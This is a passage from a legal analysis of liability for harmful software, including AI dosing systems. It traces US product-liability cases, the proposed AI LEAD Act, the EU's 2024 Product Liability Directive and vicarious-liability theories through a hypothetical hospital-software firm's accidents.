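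Two years after *Beshada*, the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from that decision, with three of the same judges taking part. Carol Ann Feldman had permanently grey teeth. Her father, a doctor, had given her an antibiotic throughout her early childhood, from 1960 to the end of 1963, and he identified it as Declomycin, made by Lederle. Lederle argued that nobody had known of the side effect when it wrote the drug's literature, and the jury found for the company. The Supreme Court held that drug companies were subject to strict liability but had to warn only of dangers they knew or should have known about, since a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". It accepted that strict liability and negligence might be "functional equivalents" in warning cases.

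But the court kept an important difference from negligence, where the patient must prove that the company should have known about the risk. Under *Feldman* the company must prove that the information was not reasonably available. The court placed this burden on the company because it is the expert, often does its own testing, and put the drug on the market for profit. It also expected the company to know what an expert in the field would know, and to take account of less formal evidence such as complaints from doctors.

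This rule would help patients a good deal if courts applied it to software. In the smell accident, Calder would have to show that reasonable testing would not have revealed the danger. If nobody can now work out what such testing would have found, Calder would lose, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the patients would lose for lack of evidence.

Lederle could not meet that burden for the whole period. In November 1962 it wrote to the FDA proposing a warning about discoloured teeth on all its drugs of this type. The FDA replied that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin and excluded that drug from the warning. Lederle kept selling Declomycin without a warning until December 1963. The court thought Lederle plainly knew enough to warn by the end of 1962, and ordered a new trial. It added that a company that learns of a danger after the sale must tell the doctors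 who already have the drug.

*Feldman* did not overrule *Beshada*, but limited it to the circumstances of that case. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey concluded in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that asbestos makers still could not use the state-of-the-art defence, and that treating them differently from other manufacturers did not violate their right to equal protection. A 2020 case summary from New Jersey Courts still recites the *Beshada* holding. It is hard to find a principle behind this difference in treatment. The *Feldman* court stressed that drugs are vital to health, which could justify leniency towards drug companies, but not a stricter rule for asbestos than for all other products.

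Massachusetts relied partly on *Beshada* when it adopted its own hindsight rule, which its highest court abandoned in *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998). A woman's silicone breast implants had ruptured, and the leaking gel had permanently scarred her chest muscles. The jury found the manufacturer negligent, so she kept her damages regardless of the court's decision on strict liability. The court held that a manufacturer would no longer be liable for failing to warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. It would still have to know what an expert knows, and to warn at least its purchasers about dangers it discovered later.

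By then only about four states, including Massachusetts, still used hindsight, and Colorado, Louisiana and New Jersey had moved away from it. The Massachusetts judges thought that the law's goal was "to induce conduct that is capable of being performed", and that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. The *Beshada* judges had already answered this objection by writing that they were deciding who should pay, not requiring anyone to do the impossible. The two courts disagreed about what liability is for. Liability for undiscoverable danger does little to change behaviour beyond encouraging research, but if liability is also a way of sharing losses, the fact that nobody could have prevented the injury is not a reason to leave the loss with the victim.

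The law firm Nutter illustrates the majority rule with a town's lawsuit against Monsanto under Massachusetts law over caulk containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. A federal appeals court held that in 1969 nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the PCBs would escape into the air at levels requiring a clean-up, so the town's warranty claim failed.

So in most states, Calder would owe nothing to the first patients who lost their sense of smell, unless reasonable testing would have revealed the danger. Patients harmed later would have a much stronger claim, because once several people had reported the same unusual loss, Calder would have to warn the hospitals, and it could switch off the pulsing everywhere the same day.

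### Whether software is a product

None of this helps a patient if the court decides that Calder did not sell a product. Courts have had two reasons for not treating software as a product.

A firm may avoid strict liability if it provides a service. The leading New Jersey example, which *Feldman* summarizes, is a dentist whose needle broke in a patient's jaw. He was not strictly liable because he was selling his skill rather than needles. But a beauty salon was strictly liable when a permanent wave inflamed a customer's skin. The court thought that doctors and dentists were too important to public health to face strict liability, and that hairdressers were not. Drug companies were not exempt as doctors were, because they sell goods for profit and do not exercise judgment about individual patients.

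Calder falls between the dentist and the drug company. Its software replaces a doctor's judgment about individual patients, but the firm sells the same software to hundreds of hospitals and can spread the cost of injuries among them. Traynor's reasons for strict liability apply to Calder about as well as to a bottling company.

The other reason is that software conveys information. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, for example in suits that blamed Dungeons & Dragons or video games for violent deaths. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible property but includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar way. By 2023 courts had divided over apps. A Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that the app had distracted the Lyft driver who hit the plaintiff. A California state judge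 thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in California found that certain features of social media platforms were enough like tangible goods to count as products.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida extended this reasoning to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit a mother brought after her son's suicide. The judge treated the Character A.I. app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The design claims concerned the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its characters' human mannerisms. The company also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

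The line between design and ideas is hard to apply to a chatbot because the harm usually comes through its words. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. But almost any harmful output results from some design choice, so this reasoning could make the exception for ideas very small.

Calder is an easier case for strict liability because its software sends a rate to a pump without anyone having to read it and act on it. A competitor whose software only recommends a dose for a nurse to enter looks more like the publisher of a dosing handbook, but it would be strange if a firm could avoid strict liability by having a nurse press a button that she presses every time.

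*Garcia* was a preliminary ruling by one trial court applying Florida law, so no other court has to follow it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, nevertheless treats it as confirmation that courts are applying their analysis of social media to AI. The post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog is more sceptical. It suggests that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits could instead overwhelm the AI industry.

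Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a single day in October 2026, and many of their claims resembled those Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Even a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would not end the argument over foreseeability. In a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

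### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in 2025. The bill would settle the product question nationwide by establishing that AI systems "are products". Its definition covers software that makes recommendations as well as software that acts, and fixed rules as well as machine learning, so it would include both Calder and the competitor with the button.

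An injured person could win by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the software, or a defective condition that made the software unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use. The developer would be strictly liable for a defective condition even if it "exercised all possible care", a phrase taken almost word for word from section 402A.

The bill's unusual definition of design includes the choice of training data, the testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system. A developer could not argue that it never designed what its software learned to do, so pulsing would count as part of Calder's design.

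But a patient who claimed that the design was defective would ordinarily have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm", unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A patient who complained about the lack of a warning would have to prove that Calder knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it in light of scientific knowledge when the software left its control. *Feldman* put that burden on the company instead. Software like Calder's runs on the firm's own servers and arguably never leaves its control, so a court might judge Calder by what it could have known on the day of the injury.

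So the patients who lost their sense of smell would probably fail on both claims. Calder would be responsible for the pulsing, but not for a consequence nobody could have foreseen.

The bill's wording leaves the patients one possible argument. It expressly requires a foreseeable risk for the careless design claim, but not for the strict claim for a defective condition, where only the use of the software has to be foreseeable. Their lawyers would argue that software that destroys people's sense of smell in ordinary use is in a defective condition, regardless of what anyone knew about the risk. Calder would reply that Congress cannot have meant to let people avoid the foreseeability test by relabeling the same complaint. Both readings are possible, and a court would face much the same choice as between *Beshada* and *Vassallo*.

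Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a deployer such as a hospital would be liable only if it substantially modified the software or deliberately misused it, or if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. States could keep stronger protections. Durbin and Hawley explain in their summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over an earlier injury.

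The bill went to a Senate committee when its sponsors introduced it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 senators from both parties were still pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, which suggests that Congress had not yet passed the bill.

### The perfection tax

In July 2026 Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's AI project, pointed to a problem in the part of product liability that remains truly strict. Under the Third Restatement, a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker manifestly intended, and the maker is liable however careful it was. This test works for an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate in response to particular physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned.

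Developers usually express an AI system's safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The developer then intends the safe outcome itself, so every crash or harmful message departs from that intention and counts as a malfunction, even if nobody could have prevented it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

Suppose Calder adds a safeguard meant to ensure that its software never gives a patient a harmful dose of insulin. The safeguard prevents most of the remaining errors but misses the patient who falls into a coma. Calder would be strictly liable for the coma, while a competitor with no safeguard could say that its software had worked as intended. The competitor would pay less even though its patients were in more danger.

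It is unclear whether courts would read the definition this literally. Every carmaker intends its cars not to crash, but courts do not treat every crash as a manufacturing defect. They could decide that the intended design of an AI system is the trained model as the developer tested and released it. Geistfeld would probably answer that a car can also be compared with its blueprint, while a safeguard written as a goal can be compared only with that goal.

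He proposes returning to section 402A, which he thinks originally rested on a kind of warranty that the product would not malfunction in ways that disappoint consumers' expectations. Liability would depend on whether the software performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. People adequately warned of an inherent danger do not expect the software to eliminate it, so the coma would not be a malfunction. The tenfold and repeated doses would count as malfunctions because no hospital expects them.

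It is less clear who the consumer is. Calder warned the hospitals, but the unconscious patient never read the warning. For prescription drugs, American courts have often accepted a warning to the doctor in place of one to the patient, and they might do the same here.

The smell accident is harder still. Nobody expects a dosing program to take away their sense of smell, and the test depends on what consumers expected, not on what Calder could have foreseen. On its face, the test would therefore give these patients a better claim than they would have in Massachusetts. Calder might try to defeat the claim by warning hospitals that its software invents dosing schedules whose long-term effects are unknown. A court could fairly reply, as the New Jersey judges did in *Feldman*, that such a warning is too vague to inform anyone.

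Ramakrishnan, Geistfeld's co-drafter on the American Law Institute project, defends the negligence standard. His proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction also depends on what counts as a malfunction. He wants to protect useful software, so he has a reason to avoid a definition that treats every harmful output as a malfunction.

The other people taking part include judges, lawyers for injured people, Benjamin Zipursky and Catherine Sharkey, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Only members and participants can read the project documents. The finished principles would not cover the financial losses and emotional distress that the AI LEAD Act covers.

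## The European Union's rule for defective software

American courts are still deciding liability for defective software case by case, but the European Union has settled it by legislation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes software a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Member states must pass matching national laws by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, which would have left products released on 9 December under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

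Suppose Calder starts selling its dosing software to European hospitals in January 2027. If it had already been selling there, the old rules would govern the software in use. However, according to the law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules.

### Which software, and whose losses

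The Directive lists software among products, along with electricity and raw materials. In the notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government explains that it makes no difference whether a program sits on a device or in the cloud, and that leaving software undefined makes room for future technology. Austria's draft expressly includes software rented as a service, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). So Calder could not argue in Europe, as it might in New Jersey, that it sells a service, as a dentist does.

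An online service that a product needs in order to work counts as a component. The German government's example is a self-driving car whose navigation depends on live traffic data. If the feed suddenly fails and the car crashes, the carmaker and the data provider are both liable, provided the carmaker agreed to the connection.

A firm that gives software away in the course of business can still be liable for it. The exclusion covers only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a dose calculator is not liable under these rules, but if Calder builds the calculator into its own product, Calder is liable for the volunteer's mistakes as well as its own.

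Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. A patient can recover lost earnings and the cost of care, while compensation for pain depends on national law. A hospital whose pumps burn out cannot claim, and neither can someone who loses only money because a budgeting app gave bad advice.

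Calder's contracts cannot limit what it owes an injured patient. It can agree with the hospital or a supplier about who reimburses whom, but the patient may sue any liable firm for the whole loss. If Calder were American, the patient could also sue whoever imported the software into the Union or represented Calder there.

### What counts as a defect

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Unlike the American Third Restatement, the Directive does not require the injured person to describe a better design. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, cybersecurity rules, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Software is not defective merely because its maker later released a better version.

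The word "entitled" means that the court decides how much safety people may legitimately expect, regardless of what the patient believed. A program that turns 10 millilitres into 100, or gives a paused dose of morphine twice, plainly falls short of that standard.

One item on the list resembles Geistfeld's "perfection tax". If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. If Calder sold a separate program for catching dangerous doses, any dose it missed would weigh toward finding the program defective. But this is only one of nine listed circumstances, so a court could still find that nobody is entitled to expect such a program to catch every dangerous dose. The rule is therefore milder than the automatic liability Geistfeld worries about.

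### Evidence on the firm's servers

The patient in the transfer accident needs Calder's records to prove her case. Under the Directive, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order Calder to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require Calder to present the evidence in an understandable form. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that this may mean compiling and classifying the evidence, whereas American lawyers would expect to hand over documents as they are. If Calder does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective.

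The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but presumptions can help her. The court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in foreseeable use. Once she has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause such injuries. A repeated morphine dose looks like an obvious malfunction, and stopped breathing is a typical result. So she can win without finding the faulty line of code, unless Calder rebuts the presumptions. If the porters or nurses were also careless, Calder still owes her the full amount and would have to seek a share from the hospital.

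A further presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the technology is so complex. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and Calder has to prove the contrary. This matters most for the parts of Calder's software that learned their behaviour from data. If Calder's own engineers cannot explain why the model chose a dose, the patient can hardly be expected to, and Calder will struggle to rebut the presumption. Opaque software tends to protect the firm that built it in ordinary negligence cases, but here it can work against the firm.

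The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has called for official guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Jones Day points out that the Directive does not define "obvious malfunction" or "excessive difficulty", and that Sweden thinks the presumptions in effect reverse the burden of proof. The draft laws in Finland and Sweden also drop "excessive", which would make the last presumption easier to use. Reed Smith doubts that this is allowed, because member states may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where it gives them a choice.

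### Updates, and software that goes on learning

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This is sensible for a lathe, since the manufacturer has no control over what happens in a customer's workshop. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, if the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates, whether or not it does.

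This rule covers the keystroke accident because the missing patch is itself a ground of liability. Calder cannot defend itself by arguing that its screen worked on the day it shipped. Unlike in a negligence claim, the patient does not have to show that waiting for the quarterly release was unreasonable.

It also affects the smell accident, because the software began pulsing the drug only after learning from patients. Calder cannot argue that the program was harmless when released and became dangerous only later, since the program learned on Calder's servers.

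The text sets no date on which control ends, so on its wording a firm that has stopped supporting an old program but could still send out a patch remains responsible for the program's safety. Time limits on claims limit this responsibility. An injured person has three years to sue after she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. The ten years start again if somebody substantially modifies the product and then supplies it, but an ordinary bug fix would not restart them.

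### The development risk defence

Calder's best argument in the smell accident is the development risk defence, which the Directive keeps from the 1985 text with one important change. A firm is not liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The drug company in *Feldman* also carried the burden of proof.

The leading case on the meaning of "knowledge" is *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain's version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, dismissed the suit because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the wording wrongly. The court also explained that the standard is the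 most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of normal industry practice or what the firm itself knew. However, that knowledge must have been accessible when the firm released the product.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, illustrated the limit with two researchers who publish the same finding. One works at an American university and publishes in an international journal in English. The other works in Manchuria and publishes in Chinese, in a local journal that nobody outside the region reads. A European manufacturer should know about the first paper but might be excused for missing the second. Online indexes and machine translation have since made papers like the second much easier to find, so the same test probably excuses less ignorance now than it did in 1997. A firm could hardly call its own logs inaccessible, even if no outside scientist can read them.

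In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court held that a firm that keeps supplying a product with a known risk cannot rely on the defence merely because it cannot tell which items are dangerous. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period when the infections occurred, no test could identify an infected bag. The blood authority argued that the defect in each bag was undiscoverable. The judge rejected this argument because the risk was already known.

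The insulin accident is similar, because Calder knows about the error but cannot tell which patient it will affect. Under the reasoning in the blood case, Calder cannot use the development risk defence, so liability depends on whether the software was defective.

The blood case also helps the patient in the coma on that point. The judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, because doctors knew about the risk but had not told patients, and that it did not matter whether the authority could have avoided the infections. Calder likewise warned the hospitals, but the warning never reached her. Calder would reply that an infected bag is a bad item among good ones, while its software treats everyone the same way and has a rare side effect, like many useful drugs. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken artificial hip, another English judge disagreed with part of the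 blood decision and held that courts may consider whether a risk was avoidable. Calder would probably win under that approach, because nobody could reasonably have removed the error and doctors calculating by hand do worse. However, English decisions do not bind courts in the Union, and the Directive's list of circumstances mentions neither cost nor avoidability. She has an arguable case under the Directive, though not in negligence.

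Medicine had never described the mechanism behind the smell accident, which helps Calder rely on the defence. But researchers can discover that patients are losing their sense of smell without knowing why, and simple smell tests have existed for decades. If a year-long trial with a few hundred volunteers would have revealed the harm, the patients could argue that existing knowledge did allow somebody to discover the defect, even if no sensible firm would have thought of that trial. The text contains no exception for expensive or far-fetched research.

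Taken that far, though, the argument nearly eliminates the defence, because most harms that show up in patients would show up in a large enough trial. The Court of Justice's concern with accessible knowledge suggests asking only what scientists had already found or could have worked out from those findings. If nothing in the literature linked pulsed drugs to nerve damage, Calder would probably defeat the first patients' claims. Most American courts would reach the same result.

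The change from 1985 concerns timing. The old defence depended on knowledge on the day the product went into circulation. The new one adds knowledge "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", joined by "or". Calder's lawyers could read the "or" as a choice, so that ignorance on the day of release would be enough. The German government's bill rules out that reading. If the manufacturer kept control after release, the defence depends on knowledge at the moment the product left its control.

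This is hard to apply to software that never leaves its maker's control. Calder is still running the program when the first patients sue, and by then their complaints have made the danger known. On a literal reading, Calder would lose the defence against every patient, including the first, because of knowledge that came from their injuries. A court would more likely look at what was known on the day each patient was hurt. The first few would then lose, but patients hurt after the reports began to show a pattern would win, because the defect was discoverable by then.

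### Countries with and without the defence

Even the first patients would win in Finland. The Directive lets a country keep an existing rule that makes firms liable for undiscoverable defects, if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Faegre Drinker and Jones Day both report that Finland has long had such a rule and is keeping it.

Most of the countries whose plans are public are keeping the defence, including Sweden, Denmark, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Austria. Germany is also keeping it, with exceptions. Manufacturers of authorised genetically modified products cannot use it for defects caused by the genetic engineering, and a separate statute governs most medicines. Hungary limits the defence for medicines that patients took as instructed. None of these exceptions would help Calder's patients, because Calder sells software.

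According to Jones Day, Sweden and Germany justify the defence by saying that it keeps insurance prices predictable and preserves the incentive to innovate. The insurance argument has some force, because an insurer has no data from which to price a danger that nobody has imagined. But Finland has long gone without the defence, which shows at least that a European country can manage without it.

A country that now has the defence cannot simply copy Finland. New exceptions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. The country also normally has to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government worried about the smell accident could probably propose an exception for software that controls medical treatment, but not one for all products.

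By the start of December 2026, at least five of the 27 member states had passed their laws. Hungary was first, in December 2025. Croatia and Lithuania followed in June 2026, according to Reed Smith, and Slovakia has also passed its law, according to Wolf Theiss. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release that week announced that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

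Other countries will be late. In late November, Wolf Theiss listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia as having no law in place. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so until those countries act, people injured there have to rely on the old national rules. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products released from 9 December. The Polish and Slovenian drafts would cover only products released after the new law takes effect, so a dosing program released in Poland in the meantime could stay under the old rules.

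### What national fault law still has to do

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some circumstances courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. Wolf Theiss describes the product directive as the Union's principal framework since then for no-fault liability when AI causes harm.

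As a result, claims that fall outside the product directive depend on each country's own fault law, with no common European rules to make proof easier. These include most claims against the hospital. The directive treats a hospital as a manufacturer only if it develops dosing software for its own use, or substantially modifies Calder's software without Calder's consent and puts it into service. If the hospital merely ignored Calder's warning about insulin, the patient has to prove under national law that it was careless. Someone who loses only money, or whom a hiring program rejects because of her race, also has to prove fault under national law unless a contract or a discrimination statute helps her.

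The Directive does not affect national claims based on something other than a product defect. Denmark relies on this to keep a rule that distributors must disprove their own fault once the injured person has shown the defect, the damage and the link between them. The German government's notes likewise describe product liability as existing alongside ordinary liability for fault. In June 2026, however, Faegre Drinker still considered it unsettled whether injured people in Germany could use both against a manufacturer. The answer would hardly matter for the first patients who lost their sense of smell, because Calder was not careless in missing the danger if nobody could have discovered it.

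## Answering for software as an employer answers for employees

If a nurse, while working, carelessly gives a patient the same dose of morphine twice because she did not read the chart, the hospital that employs her must pay for the harm. The patient does not have to prove that the hospital itself was careless or that any product was defective. This is vicarious liability, and American lawyers often call the rule for employers *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Several scholars want courts to apply it to software that does work people used to do.

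According to Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, the injured person has to establish three things to hold an employer liable. The first is that someone committed a tort, such as carelessly injuring somebody. The second is that the wrongdoer was an employee and not an independent contractor, which courts decide by looking at how far the firm controls the work, who supplies the equipment, and who stands to profit or lose. The third is that the employee committed the tort in the course of employment. A van driver who hits a cyclist while fetching a coffee is usually still at work, but one who has taken the van to the seaside for the weekend is on what judges call "a frolic of his own". A driver who does his job in a way the firm forbids, for example by speeding, is still at work.

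An employer is liable for an employee's careless mistake even if the employer itself took care. A hospital that hired an excellent nurse, trained her well and checked her work still pays if she carelessly gives a patient the wrong dose. In principle it can recover the money from her, because the wrong was hers. But if she took proper care and the patient was harmed anyway, there is no wrong for the hospital to answer for.

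### The drunken sailor

In March 1963 the Coast Guard ship *Tamaroa* was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn, with its crew still living aboard. Shortly after midnight a seaman named Lane came back drunk from shore leave. Walking along the dock wall, he turned three wheels about twenty times each, which let water into the dock's tanks. Nobody established why. He tried to tell two shipmates, but one thought he was joking and the other walked away. Within the hour the dock sank and the ship fell on its side, though the crew got off in time. The dock's owner sued the government for $750,000.

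In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York first considered whether the Coast Guard itself had been careless when Lane, a sailor returning from leave, flooded a dock. The judge thought the man on engineering watch should have listened to Lane, but that listening would probably not have saved the dock. The officers could have supervised returning sailors more closely, but Lane had an unblemished record and no reasonable precaution was likely to have stopped him. The government still had to pay because Lane had flooded the dock within the scope of his employment.

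Judge Henry Friendly upheld the result on appeal, in the Second Circuit's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968). He rejected the test many courts then used, which held employers liable only if the employee had been trying, however foolishly, to serve the employer. Lane plainly had not been. Friendly also doubted that economic policy could justify the result, and relied instead on a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business cannot fairly disown accidents characteristic of its activities. This accident was characteristic because sailors who live on a ship in dry dock cross the dock at night, and some of them will be drunk.

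Foreseeability means something different here from what it means in negligence. A careful officer would not have predicted that Lane would turn the wheels, and could not reasonably have prevented it. The government was still liable because housing a crew on the ship exposed the dock to a kind of risk that the general public did not pose. If Lane had broken a shop window on his way back, the government would not have had to pay, because drunk people on any city street pose the same risk.

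The Supreme Court of Canada used the same idea in a much graver case in 1999. As Huberman recounts, in *Bazley v. Curry* it held a non-profit organization liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children at its residential home, where his job gave him a parent's intimate control over them. In a companion case, the court did not hold a children's club liable for a programme director who had enticed children to his own home, since the club's activities took place in public and in groups. Both employers had given the abuser an opportunity, but only the home's work had substantially increased the risk. The court warned that employers would become involuntary insurers if no such link were required.

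In all these cases the employee had done something plainly wrong. An employer cannot avoid liability by arguing that it could not have foreseen the employee's conduct, but the employee can still argue that nobody in his position could have foreseen the harm. If a hospital doctor prescribes a standard drug in the standard way and it destroys a patient's sense of smell through a mechanism unknown to medicine, the doctor was not careless and the hospital owes nothing under this rule. How much the rule would help people hurt by software therefore depends on what counts as a wrong by software.

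### Why treat software like an employee

The simplest reason to hold firms liable for their software as they are for their employees is that they should not be able to reduce their liability by replacing people with programs. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this argument in a blog post (Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*). A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes. If it could blame AI for the same mistakes, AI would be cheaper than people and would also shield the company from liability. Huberman sees the same gap in accident law, where a firm may have to pay for an injury its staff carelessly cause but not for the same injury caused by a machine doing the task.

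This partly answers Henderson, who objects to having one system for people hurt by AI and another for everybody else. A patient suing over Calder's software would have to show that it did something that would have been careless if a nurse had done it, so her test would be no easier than that of a patient suing over a nurse.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, starts from the fact that software has no money and nobody can sue it. She argues that other writers' comparisons of AI with products, animals, slaves or "electronic persons" all describe the same arrangement, in which a person or firm in control answers for something that cannot answer for itself. The controlling party (the "principal") can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the software, while the victim can do nothing to protect herself. Calling software an agent gives it no rights in Lior's scheme.

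The arrangement has a precedent in Roman law. *Operational Agency* notes that slaves had no legal personality, so the law made masters answer for their slaves' business dealings. A master was liable in full for a deal he had ordered, and otherwise up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

Lior's reasons, however, support broader liability than her analogy does. If Calder is best placed to prevent and insure against accidents, that is a reason to make it pay for the coma as well as the double dose of morphine. But an employer does not pay for harm that a careful employee causes. Lior presents her proposal as strict liability, and it is strict in that Calder's own care would not matter, but the employment model still requires a wrong by the employee.

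Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would treat an algorithm as a company's employee when the company both benefits substantially from it and has substantial control over it. He argues that the algorithm's lack of a mind does not matter, because the law routinely attributes knowledge and intent to corporations, which have no minds either. Brady objects to this "Labor Model" in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*. She argues that *respondeat superior* lets courts hold firms responsible for employees who depart from what the firm wants, whereas an AI system carries out the firm's own design. She would treat the AI as part of the firm.

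Brady writes mainly about corporate crime and corporate knowledge, but her objection would also help people injured in accidents. If whatever the software does counts as Calder's own act, the patient need not prove an employment relationship or a link to the work. She would still have to show that what Calder did through its software was wrongful.

Other differences between software and employees matter less. Employees agree to work for an employer and owe it loyalty, and software does neither. Huberman answers that the law requires consent and loyalty because human workers have interests of their own, while software serves only the purposes of whoever deploys it. He would create a new category for software, a legal agent that is not a legal person. One consequence is that Calder could not recover its money from the wrongdoer, though an employer in principle can.

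### Judging a program's conduct

Making firms pay whenever their software hurts someone would be a kind of absolute liability, which Huberman thinks is foreign to tort law. He proposes that courts compare the software's outward behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done in the same job, which doesn't require examining the code. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has driven carelessly if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign.

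Huberman borrows an example from the law professor Ryan Abbott that compares three crane accidents. In the first, the operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, which is ordinary carelessness. In the second, a badly built crane tips over, which is a product defect. In the third, a computer is operating the crane, and it mistakes the drop-off point and drops the frame. American law treats the third accident like the second, but Abbott thinks it is more like the first, because the computer was doing the operator's job and made the same mistake. Jeffrey Gurney likewise wants courts to treat the manufacturer of a self-driving car as its driver. He thinks this would spare crash victims the cost of expert witnesses on algorithms and sensor data.

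Huberman argues that courts can treat software as acting, as a legal fiction, without believing that it does. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the best way to beat a chess computer is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, rather than to work through its code. The fiction works for carelessness, which courts judge by conduct, but less well for wrongs such as deceit, which depend on a state of mind. *Operational Agency* suggests letting the software's pursuit of goals stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety design for care. But the article uses these features as evidence to trace fault among the people behind the software, not to treat the software as the wrongdoer.

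Comparing Calder's software to a careful human gives fairly clear answers in three of the four accidents. A nurse who hears "ten" and sets the pump to 100 is careless, so Calder pays for the keystroke accident, whatever its engineers' reasons for putting off the fix. A careful nurse would check what the patient had already received before giving more morphine, so Calder also pays for the transfer accident, even if it had tested reconnection thoroughly, which would have been a good defence in an ordinary negligence claim. In the insulin accident, the software did better than doctors usually do, and a careful doctor could easily have made the same mistake, so the patient in the coma still gets nothing.

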